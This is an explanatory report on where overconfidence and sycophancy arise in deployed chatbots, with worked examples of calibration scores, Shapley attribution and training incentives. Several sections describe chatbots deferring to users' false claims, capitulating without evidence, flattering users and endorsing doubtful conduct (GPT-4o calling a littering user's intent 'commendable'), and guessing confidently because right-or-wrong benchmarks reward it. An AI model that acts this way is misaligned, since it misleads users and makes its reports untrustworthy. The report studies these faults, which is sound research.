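# Which layer of a deployed chatbot produces overconfidence and flattery

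## The parts of a deployed chatbot and the measures of overconfidence and flattery

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model inside a product. The model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it gets its behaviour from several rounds of training. The company that runs the product adds formatting, written instructions, stored notes about the user, settings that control word choice, and a user interface. In this report, a layer is any separable part of the chatbot that shapes its answers, not one of the stages of computation inside the neural network, which are also called layers.

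An overconfident chatbot shows more confidence than its accuracy justifies. A sycophantic one sacrifices accuracy or sound judgment to tell users what they want to hear. Either fault could arise in almost any layer, and the layer matters because different people control different layers. Data curators choose the text for early training, and trainers choose the later examples and rewards. The business that deploys the model, called the operator, writes its standing instructions, and designers build the interface.

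Some layers are also much quicker to change than others. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published every stage of its training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining the 32-billion-parameter version took about 47 days and post-training about 9. By contrast, when an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users, OpenAI changed the written instructions late on a Sunday night and then took about 24 hours to restore the previous model, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025). But an instruction against flattery covers only one product, and any other business that builds on the same model still gets the model's trained tendency to flatter.

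### One question on its way through the system

Suppose a user types, "Which city is farther north, Rome or New York? I'm pretty sure it's New York." Rome is farther north by about one degree of latitude.

The model draws mostly on what it learned in pretraining, in which developers train the network to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, papers, code and other text. The resulting base model continues a document and has no fixed role as an assistant, so it might follow the user's message with a forum reply or more quiz questions. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and these probabilities reflect both what the training text contained about the two cities and how people in that text tend to answer one another. Pretraining can change what the model gets right and how closely its probabilities follow the facts.

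Many developers end pretraining on a smaller, selected mix of data. This phase is called mid-training, and *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) places it between large-scale pretraining and post-training. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens, compared with up to 5.9 trillion in the main phase. Ettinger and colleagues included instructions and written-out reasoning to prepare the model for later stages. Mid-training can therefore teach an assistant's manner to a model that is still called a base model.

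Post-training is everything after pretraining, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts, pair each with a response the model should give, and train the network to reproduce that response. At OpenAI, the responses come from people or from existing models. The task is still next-token prediction, but in the OLMo 2 training runs that *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) documents, only the assistant's tokens count towards the error that training reduces. SFT can change the model's default voice. If the example responses open with a compliment or never admit doubt, the model picks up those habits along with the content.

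Preference tuning works from comparisons. Raters, who may be people or other models, look at two responses to one prompt and mark the better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to these choices: a model that gives each response a score, *r*. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe the widely used Bradley–Terry form, in which the chance that raters prefer response *y* to response *y′* on prompt *x* depends only on the gap between the scores:

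$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred; with a gap of 2, the higher-scoring one has about an 88% chance. Reinforcement learning then shifts the chatbot's model towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving far from where it started. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. For the question about Rome, a pair might contain a blunt correction and a gentle one, or a correction and an agreement. Preference tuning makes the responses that raters prefer more likely, so it can change tone, length and how readily the model contradicts a user.

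Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program instead of a rater to check the result, either by comparing it with a stored answer or by running code against tests. If the stored answer is "Rome" and the program checks only the final answer, "Rome" earns the reward and "New York" does not, however confident the response sounds. RLVR can change how often the model is right on checkable problems and how it reasons about them. Olmo 3 went through SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order. Commercial training is less orderly. OpenAI, for example, combines several reward signals within reinforcement learning, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and user approval.

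When a user sends a message to a trained model, software first wraps it in a chat template, fixed markup that labels text as coming from the system, the user or the assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) shows one multiple-choice question with and without a template. The plain version ends in "Answer:", while the templated version puts the question under a user label and "Answer:" under an assistant label. The wording barely differs, but the template can change who a sentence is attributed to. For example, "Rome is farther north" may reach the model as the user's claim or as the model's own earlier reply.

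The system prompt comes before the conversation and contains the operator's instructions, which might ask for warmth, brevity or a particular persona. Memory adds notes from earlier chats, for instance that this user teaches geography. Both are text that can change the chatbot's tone, how much expertise it assumes the user has and how much it hedges, without changing the trained network. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) sets out a chain of command for conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. It includes avoiding sycophancy among the defaults, which an operator or user can override.

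The network now gives each candidate token *i* a raw score, or logit, *x*<sub>i</sub>, and the sampling software turns the logits into probabilities with a temperature *τ*:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{x_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{x_j/\tau}}$$

If the only two candidates are "Rome", with a logit of 2, and "New York", with a logit of 1, then "Rome" has a probability of 73% at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. Temperature changes how often the model picks the less likely answer, but not the ranking. An operator can also generate several full answers and show only the one a reward model scores highest, a method known as best-of-*N*.

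The interface is the last layer, and its designers decide whether the user sees a confidence figure, a warning about mistakes, links to sources or the model's reasoning. These choices can change how certain an answer looks without changing the answer itself. Developers may also use ratings from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in the next round of training, so the interface can affect an earlier layer.

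### Calibration and its scores

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A model is calibrated if, of all the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% are right, and likewise at every other level. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort *N* answers into *M* bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weight each gap by the number of answers in the bin, |*B*<sub>m</sub>|:

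$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here is an invented model that answers 100 questions:

| Bin | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Middle | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| High | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.115. The model is slightly underconfident in the low bin and overconfident in the other two, but ECE adds the sizes of the gaps and ignores their signs. Keeping the signs gives an average overconfidence of 0.095. A reliability diagram also shows the direction of each gap, because it plots accuracy against confidence and overconfident bins fall below the diagonal.

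ECE has known weaknesses, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, review. It depends on how the researcher draws the bins, and a model can push it to zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence every time. The invented model is right 67 times in 100, so a flat "67%" on every answer would have an ECE of zero and would tell the user nothing about which answers to doubt. For this reason many papers add the Brier score, the mean squared distance between the confidence *p̂*<sub>i</sub> and the outcome *y*<sub>i</sub>, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

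$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

A wrong answer at 95% confidence scores 0.90, and a right one scores 0.0025. If every answer in the table has its bin's average confidence, the model's Brier score is 0.216. Giving every answer 67% confidence scores 0.221, which is slightly worse, despite a perfect ECE. Some papers also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC measures only ranking, so it would stay the same if a model inflated all its confidences by the same amount.

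Two ECE figures are comparable only if they were calculated the same way. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use ten equal bins and score the confidence in all four options of a question, while other researchers score only the option the model chose.

### Three readings of confidence

All of these scores need a confidence value for each answer, and a chatbot offers at least three kinds.

One measure of confidence is the token probability, which the network already computes. For a multiple-choice question, this can be the probability of the answer's letter. For a longer answer, it is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens. This product shrinks with length, so ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35. Researchers often correct for this by taking the *T*-th root for an answer of *T* tokens, which gives 0.9 in this example. In a variant called P(True), they show the model an answer, ask whether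 it is correct, and measure the probability of the token "true".

Verbalized confidence is the confidence level a model outputs when prompted for one, as a percentage or as a choice from a scale. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, for example, convert seven phrases from "very low" to "very high" into numbers from 0 to 1.

Overconfidence can also be measured by how assertive an ordinary answer sounds to a reader, including whether it hedges. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026), a second model rates this tone from 0 to 1 by how strongly and confidently a statement presents its arguments. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, object to giving a hedge such as "probably" a fixed value, because readers take it as a fuzzy range. Instead, they ask each reader for a lower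 and an upper bound and fit a probability distribution to the replies.

The network's probability, its stated confidence, and the tone of its text can differ for a single answer. The network may give "Rome" a probability of 0.6, output "90%" when the user asks how sure it is, and have written "Rome is farther north" with no hedge. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that users see only the text and so depend on the stated figure and the tone. They ask evaluators to specify which signal each evaluation tests. The distinction also matters for finding the layer responsible, because a system prompt that bans hedging can remove a "probably" while the network's probability remains split between the two cities.

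### Forms of sycophancy

Sycophancy is harder to define. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and found no consistent definition. It sorts sycophantic behaviours by target (the user's position or the user as a person) and by whether they are explicit or expressed through framing, omission and tone.

Deference is movement towards a claim or opinion that the user has stated, as when the chatbot answers "New York" because the user leaned that way. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement as sycophantic when the model echoes a claim that contradicts the answer it would otherwise produce, so a researcher also has to ask the question without the user's remark. A model that answers "New York" both times is making a factual error, not deferring to the user.

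Capitulation comes later in the conversation. For example, the chatbot correctly answers "Rome", the user replies "I don't think that's right" without offering new evidence, and the chatbot apologises and switches to New York.

A chatbot can praise the user whether its answer is right or wrong. When the right answer is Rome, for example, it might say, "What a sharp question, you clearly know your maps. It's Rome." Praise and agreement are therefore separate measurements, and a chatbot may do a lot of one and little of the other.

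Social sycophancy covers advice and personal matters, where there is often no fact to get wrong. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as excessive preservation of the user's "face", a sociological term for the self-image a person wants to keep up in company. A chatbot can do this by validating feelings, endorsing doubtful conduct, being indirect or accepting a questionable premise. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether it was wrong to leave bags of trash on a tree branch in a park that had no bins. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable", while a human reply said the user should have taken the trash home. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) treats praise as the explicit form, and social sycophancy as the implicit form, of one tendency to flatter and affirm. According to *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), social sycophancy need not involve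 any change in the model's underlying judgment, so a test of factual answers can miss it.

### Holding on too firmly and letting go too easily

A chatbot can seem overconfident in its first answer, then doubt it too much and capitulate when challenged. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) starts from this apparent paradox and compares models with an ideal observer that follows Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

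Say the model gives Rome a probability of 0.8, and this user is right about such questions 60% of the time. The user says New York. The revised probability of Rome is

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.8}{0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.2} \approx 0.73$$

The right reaction is to become a little less sure and keep the answer. A model that treats its first answer as certain does not become any less sure, and a capitulating model switches to New York. Changing an answer is a fault only when the evidence does not support the change. If the objection comes from an atlas that is right 90% of the time, the same calculation gives Rome a probability of 0.31, and the model should switch.

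Fixing one fault can therefore worsen the other. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, describe deference on factual questions as a failure of a generally useful process, the revision of answers in response to new information. The model gives the user's bare assertion more weight than it deserves. On that account, training a model to resist users may also make it less responsive to good evidence. They also argue that a revision should be judged by the support available at the time, since an unsupported assertion can happen to be true.

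Hedging creates a similar conflict. Saying "perhaps" is good calibration when a model is uncertain, but Cheng and colleagues count hedged and indirect language as a way of saving the user's face, so adding hedges could improve a chatbot's score for overconfidence and worsen its score for flattery. Sometimes the two faults occur together. Ye and colleagues list one behaviour in which a chatbot matches its expressed confidence to the user's certainty regardless of the evidence, which makes it overconfident whenever the user is sure and wrong.

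*Room to Reconsider* (2026) recommends that tests of pushback report how often a model corrects itself as well as how often it caves, since a model that never changed an answer would score perfectly if only caving were measured.

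## How a behaviour can be traced to one layer

To claim that one layer causes part of a chatbot's flattery is to compare the chatbot with a copy that differs only in that layer. For stages of training, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, write the comparison as a difference between two scores:

$$\tau = Y(1) - Y(0)$$

Here *Y*(1) is the finished model's score on some measure, and *Y*(0) is the score it would have if the updates from one stage had never happened. The developer has only the finished model, so someone has to train a model without those updates or estimate how it would behave. The same definition works for layers outside the network, such as the system prompt. In that case, *Y*(0) is the score with a different prompt, and a researcher can measure both scores directly.

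The measured effect of a layer depends on what replaces it. For example, deleting a flattering system prompt will usually change the chatbot's behaviour by a different amount than replacing it with an instruction to be blunt. Researchers can't simply remove pretraining, because an untrained network outputs random tokens, so the only useful comparison is between models from different pretraining runs.

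Some published percentages are shares of variance, which measure how much of the difference in a behaviour a factor explains. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, pressed 56 open models to abandon correct answers and asked why some gave way more often than others. Model size, including the way it altered the effect of post-training, accounted for about 63% of the variation they could explain, and post-training by itself for about 15%. This does not mean that post-training produces 15% of sycophancy. If post-training had raised flattery by exactly ten points in every model in a sample, its share of the variance would be zero. Variance shares also depend on which outcome is measured. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the choice of prompt explained 36% of the variance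 in the originality of the models' ideas, but only 4% of the variance in the number of ideas.

### Designs and the access they need

The easiest way to study training is to test checkpoints that a developer has already saved. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) gave 13 checkpoints from five lineages the same questions, with the options in the same order. (A lineage is a base model and the models trained from it.) The difference between neighbouring checkpoints is the total effect of the stage between them. It does not show which part of the stage was responsible, since a new stage usually changes the data, objective and settings at once. The method also depends on which checkpoints developers release. Of the six model families that De Marez and colleagues used, only OLMo 2 offered the base, SFT, DPO and final models at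 one size.

To test whether one part of training causes a behaviour, researchers change that part and retrain the model. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested 32 cognitive biases this way, such as reacting differently to "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate". They took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and trained each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They repeated every run with three random seeds, because two runs of the same training can differ by chance. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. But OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so this result can be attributed to the base model as a whole, but not specifically to its pretraining text.

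Retraining takes a lot of compute, and Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining one model on several corpora unrealistic. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate a stage's effect from a record of the original training run. They checked their estimates by retraining small and medium-sized models with a stage skipped. The correlation between estimated and real effects was 0.86 to 0.98 for a language model that learned to detect toxic comments, but 0.55 to 0.84 for an image classifier. Their bound on the error grows exponentially with the number of training steps after the stage, so the method is least reliable for early training. They leave open whether it works on large models.

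Layers made of text are much easier to swap. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave 13 models the same news items in four versions: alone, with a description of the user's political type, with the user's opinion, and with both. Experiments like this need only a developer interface, which lets other companies' programs send text to a model and set its options. Chat templates are harder to swap because a developer interface normally adds them automatically. Yao and colleagues had the weights, so they could run every checkpoint with and without a template.

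A sampling sweep repeats the same prompts at several temperatures. It also works through a developer interface if the company exposes the temperature setting. GPT-5-mini's interface fixes the temperature at 1, according to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026). The researcher should draw several answers at each setting, because differences among one model's answers to the same prompt accounted for 10% to 34% of the variance in the study of creative tasks.

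In an interface experiment, the researcher randomly assigns users to see the same answer with or without a feature such as a confidence figure. Any effect therefore appears in the users, for example in how much they trust a wrong answer. Researchers can run the experiment without access to a model by using a mock-up with prewritten answers, but only the company can randomize the real product. A rise in users' trust is also measured in different units from a rise in the model's rate of agreement, so the two cannot be added as shares of one total.

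| Design | What changes | What stays fixed | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint comparison | The stage of training | Questions, template, prompt, sampling | Weights of the saved checkpoints |
| Retraining | Data, reward, or a skipped stage | Starting model and the rest of the recipe | Weights, training data, recipe and computing power |
| Template swap | Markup around the text | Weights and wording | Weights, or an interface that accepts raw text |
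| System prompt or memory swap | Text before the conversation | Weights and the user's message | Developer interface |
| Sampling sweep | Temperature or number of candidate answers | Weights and all text | Developer interface that exposes the setting |
| Randomized interface | What the user sees around the answer | The answer | A mock-up, or the company's cooperation |
| Observation of the product | Only the user's own messages and settings | Nothing the researcher can guarantee | The product |

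### Why a layer's share depends on the order

This example uses an invented chatbot with two layers of interest, post-training ("tuning") and a flattering system prompt. The figures show how often the chatbot agrees with a false claim.

| | Neutral system prompt | Flattering system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 14% |
| Tuned model | 20% | 44% |

Together, the two layers raise the rate by 34 points, from 10% to 44%. If the researcher adds tuning first, tuning raises the rate to 20% (10 points) and the prompt adds the other 24 points. If the researcher adds the prompt first, the prompt raises the rate to 14% (4 points) and tuning adds the other 30. The same four measurements therefore put tuning's share of the rise at either 29% or 88%, depending on which layer the researcher adds first.

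Ablation, which means removing one layer from the finished chatbot, does not establish which layer causes the behaviour. Removing the tuning lowers the rate by 30 points and removing the prompt lowers it by 24. These effects add up to 54 points, but the total rise was only 34.

The discrepancy comes from the interaction, the part of the joint effect that neither layer produces alone:

$$I = 44 - (10 + 10 + 4) = 20$$

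The first 10 in the brackets is the base rate, the second 10 is the effect of tuning alone, and the 4 is the effect of the prompt alone. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses the same subtraction for three features of a prompt. Such an interaction could arise if tuning teaches the model to follow instructions, so that only the tuned model follows the flattering prompt.

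Real layers interact too. Yao and colleagues measured, in logits, how far a model's chosen answer leads the alternatives. Adding the chat template to Mistral's base model changed this lead by less than half a logit. In the post-trained Mistral model, the template raised it from roughly 5–8 logits to 14–16. That increase can't be attributed to the weights or the template alone. Interactions can also be negative. Fu and colleagues found that a user's identity and opinion together generally shifted a model's political stance by less than the sum of their separate effects.

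Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that instruction tuning raised expected calibration error by an average of 13.1 percentage points across six models, and that adding the chat template raised it by another 2.7. They tested the base model without the template and the tuned model both with and without it, but they didn't test the base model with the template. Their figures therefore reflect only one order of adding the two layers, and it is unknown whether the effect of one depends on the other.

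A Shapley value removes the dependence on order by averaging over every order. For a set *N* of *n* layers, with *v*(*S*) as the score when only the layers in *S* are present, layer *i* receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The square bracket is what layer *i* adds to the layers already in *S*, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly those layers come before *i*. With two layers there are two orders, so tuning gets (10 + 30)/2 = 20 points and the prompt gets (4 + 24)/2 = 14. These add up to 34, so tuning's share is 59%. The method splits the 20-point interaction equally between the two layers.

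*Compositional RL* (2026) lists four conditions and states that only the Shapley value satisfies all four. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable components get equal credit, a component that never changes the result gets none, and when two scores are added, each component's shares are added too. These conditions make the division consistent, but they do not show that half the interaction really belongs to each layer.

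### When an averaged share misleads

An operator who wants to know how a new system prompt would affect the tuned chatbot above needs the 24-point figure. The Shapley value of 14 averages that figure with the prompt's effect on a base model, which the operator will never deploy. The larger the interaction, the further this average can be from the prompt's effect in an actual product.

A component can raise scores on average but lower them when added to the best combination. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components that developers add to make a model work as an agent, including tools, memory and a prompt to reflect on its own work. On questions that require several facts, reflection had a slightly positive Shapley value (its average contribution across combinations) for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. But adding reflection to the best combination,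 tools alone, lowered the score from 0.233 to 0.193 over ten repeated runs. The same addition raised the score of the 70-billion-parameter version. A developer who kept every component with a positive Shapley value would have made the smaller agent worse.

De Marez and colleagues found a similar reversal for sycophancy. In 17 of 23 pairs, the post-trained model resisted pressure better than its base model. Of the six exceptions, five had 4 billion parameters or fewer. An average over all sizes would hide that post-training often made small models worse, sometimes sharply.

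The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. In the invented example, adding the two layers' effects in percentage points gives a predicted rate of 24% with both layers. Adding them in log-odds gives about 27%, which shrinks the interaction from 20 points to 17. Both scales are valid, so a researcher who reports an interaction should say which one they used.

### Obstacles to a clean comparison

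Many base models cannot complete the tests used on chatbots. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, Mistral's base model wrote no answer letter in up to a tenth of cases. OLMo 2's base model stopped answering with a letter once the user replied, so the researchers left it out of the conversational results. Failing to give a usable answer does not count as resisting the user. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, dealt with this by writing the model's first answer themselves, so that all 741 checkpoints started from the same verdict. They also marked the checkpoints that failed a set of questions with known answers.

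In their control condition, the user made only a neutral remark, but OLMo 3 7B at the end of its main pretraining phase still dropped the planted verdict with an average probability of 0.46. Without that control, a reader would have mistaken this instability for sycophancy. Other measures have similar faults. The rate of changed answers, for instance, depends on both the influence of the user's claim and how stable the model's answer was to begin with.

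When a model grades a chatbot's answers, the score depends partly on which model does the grading. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three models judge the safety of chatbot answers. The choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the average safety score, and judges' disagreements over particular answers accounted for another 17%. If studies of two different layers use different graders, part of the difference between their results may therefore come from the graders.

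Developers train the stages in sequence, so it is hard to remove one without affecting those that follow. Without SFT, preference tuning would start from a different model and could have a different effect. If the SFT model had written the responses being compared, the preference data would change too. Zhang and colleagues restart the later stages from the checkpoint before the skipped one, so the effect they attribute to the skipped stage includes any changes it causes in later stages. Even the pretrained model may already reflect chatbot behaviour, since recent pretraining text can contain the output of older chatbots.

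Outsiders usually cannot get a closed product's base model, intermediate checkpoints or training data, and may not know its system prompt. Comparing the company's app with its developer interface helps a little, but the two may differ in several layers at once.

### How far published attributions go

No published study appears to have tested all the layers in combination, for either overconfidence or sycophancy. One likely reason is that the experiment would be very large. With two versions each of pretraining, mid-training, SFT, preference tuning, RLVR, template, system prompt with memory, sampling and interface, there would be 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 combinations. The five training layers alone would require 32 separately trained models.

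Researchers have applied Shapley values to smaller sets of components, mostly to explain how well a system performs. Liu applied them to five agent components. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) tests all 16 combinations of four agent modules: planning, reasoning, action and reflection. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) divides credit among nine sources of preference data, all of which belong to one layer.

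*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) has the widest coverage of sycophancy under one grading method. It examines human preference data, the grading instructions used in reinforcement learning, and user profiles. It measures the rate of inappropriate agreement, which excludes cases where the user is right. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model had a rate 2.95 percentage points higher when trained with grading instructions that stressed values such as supportiveness than when trained with instructions that suppressed them. Placing a matching user profile just before the question raised the rate by 6.97 points across 14 models.

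These results do not establish that profiles matter more than twice as much as training rewards. The reward result comes from one small model after 1,000 training steps, with values the researchers chose because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. The profile result is an average over other models. A longer training run or a different profile could change the comparison. The experiments were also separate, so they do not test whether a profile has a larger effect on a model whose training already rewarded agreement.

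## Theory of what each training objective rewards

Every stage of training adjusts the network to improve a score. One can often work out in theory which behaviour scores best, and therefore whether a stage should increase or reduce overconfidence or flattery. The size of the effect is harder to predict because it depends on the data and on how hard the developers train the network.

### Log loss and honest probabilities

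Pretraining minimizes log loss, also called cross-entropy. For each token in the training text, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave that token. Take a group of contexts that the model cannot tell apart, and say that "Rome" comes next in a fraction *q* of them. A model that gives "Rome" a probability of *p* has an average loss of

$$L(p) = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

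which is lowest at *p* = *q*. If *q* is 0.7, the average loss is 0.61 at *p* = 0.7 and 0.69 at *p* = 0.5. At *p* = 0.95 it is 0.93, because the 30% of misses become very expensive. Statisticians call a score a proper scoring rule if reporting the true probability gives the best result on average. The Brier score is another example.

Log loss rewards a model for matching the probabilities in its training text, which may itself be wrong. If 70% of the documents on some question repeat a misconception, the loss is lowest when the model gives that misconception a 70% probability. Log loss also trains the model to agree with a mistaken speaker about as often as people in the text do. SFT uses the same loss, so it fits the model to its example responses.

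Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that pretraining should get close to the optimum. One simple way to adjust a model is to multiply the probability of every response above some cut-off by a common factor, then rescale all the probabilities so they add up to 1. If the model had given the responses above the cut-off too much probability in total, a factor slightly below 1 would lower the loss. A model that training can no longer improve this way must therefore be calibrated at that cut-off. This is weaker than having a low ECE, which covers many confidence levels.

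### Calibration over whole answers

Next-token calibration is enough for a multiple-choice question, where one letter is the whole answer. But a model can answer an open question with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and none of the three probabilities is the model's confidence in Paris. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sample 50 responses to each question at temperature 1, group them by meaning, and use the largest group's share as the model's confidence.

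Calibration over whole answers can lower the pretraining loss, even though pretraining doesn't target it directly. Suppose that, on some set of questions, the largest group of answers with the same meaning has 70% of the samples but is right only 60% of the time. Reducing the probability of every wording in the group, so that they total 60%, would cut the average loss by about 0.02. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over whole answers if and only if no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss. They then assume that pretraining makes all the easy improvements. This adjustment is easy only if the network can predict its answer before producing the first token, because it has to shift probability from that token onwards. They prove the equivalence in full, but the other two steps rest on proofs of weaker statements.

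More than 650 experiments tested the argument's predictions on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were well calibrated, and size made little difference. As predicted, base models that reasoned step by step on maths problems were not well calibrated, since a model usually cannot predict the result of a long calculation before working through it. These models were underconfident. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right but made up only a weak plurality of the 50 samples.

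RLHF, DPO and RLVR do not minimize log loss, so the argument gives no reason to expect calibration after them, though it does not prove that they destroy it. In the experiments, many post-trained models were miscalibrated, typically through overconfidence. In one Mistral lineage, the base and SFT models, both trained on log loss, were better calibrated than the DPO model. This fits the theory, but it is a single lineage, and the DPO stage changed the training data as well as the objective.

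### Why a calibrated model still makes things up

A model with calibrated probabilities can still write false sentences in a confident tone. A base model that has no information about someone's birthday can spread its probability evenly over 365 dates and be perfectly calibrated. But any single sample from it will state one date, such as "March 7", without qualification, and the user sees only that sample.

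Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on errors. They show that a language model can be used to classify statements as valid or invalid, and that a calibrated model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its error rate as a classifier. For facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, the share the model gets wrong should be at least the share that appears exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. A model that always output "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would predict the text poorly and have a high loss.

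A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), concludes that a well-aligned chatbot should be poorly calibrated. Calibration here means matching how often various statements appear in the training text, so a chatbot that admits ignorance more often than people do on the web is miscalibrated. Its confidence in the answers it does give can still match its accuracy.

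### Guessing under right-or-wrong grading

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to do this because most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model with a probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so answering gives the higher expected score however small *p* is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined use this kind of grading. The tenth, WildBench, uses a 10-point scale, on which an honest "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer with invented details.

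A penalty for errors changes the best policy. If a wrong answer costs *L* points, answering has an expected score of

$$p - L(1-p)$$

and beats abstaining only when *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%. A model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 from answering, so it should abstain and take 0.

| Penalty for an error | Answer only above | Expected score at 60% confidence |
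|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. They tested this on four models released in 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) with 4,326 factual questions. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four scored worse than a model that never answered.

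Smaller open models respond even less to the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested the same rule on 12 post-trained checkpoints of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at the 75% threshold. With that line in place, moving the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one point. The checkpoints barely used the threshold even when the prompt stated the probability that their answer was correct. So a high abstention rate may come from the wording of the prompt, and does not show that the model weighs its confidence against the penalty.

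The grading argument is harder to assign to a layer than the log-loss argument, because a benchmark does not train the model. People choose data, methods and finished models partly by their benchmark scores, so benchmarks could influence the model at any stage. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on one set of factual questions, but it gets over three-quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors by abstaining. A developer who looked only at accuracy would choose o4-mini. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked for calibration results in the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3, and found none. This is consistent with weak pressure towards calibration, though companies may run tests they do not publish.

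### Rewards from a checking program

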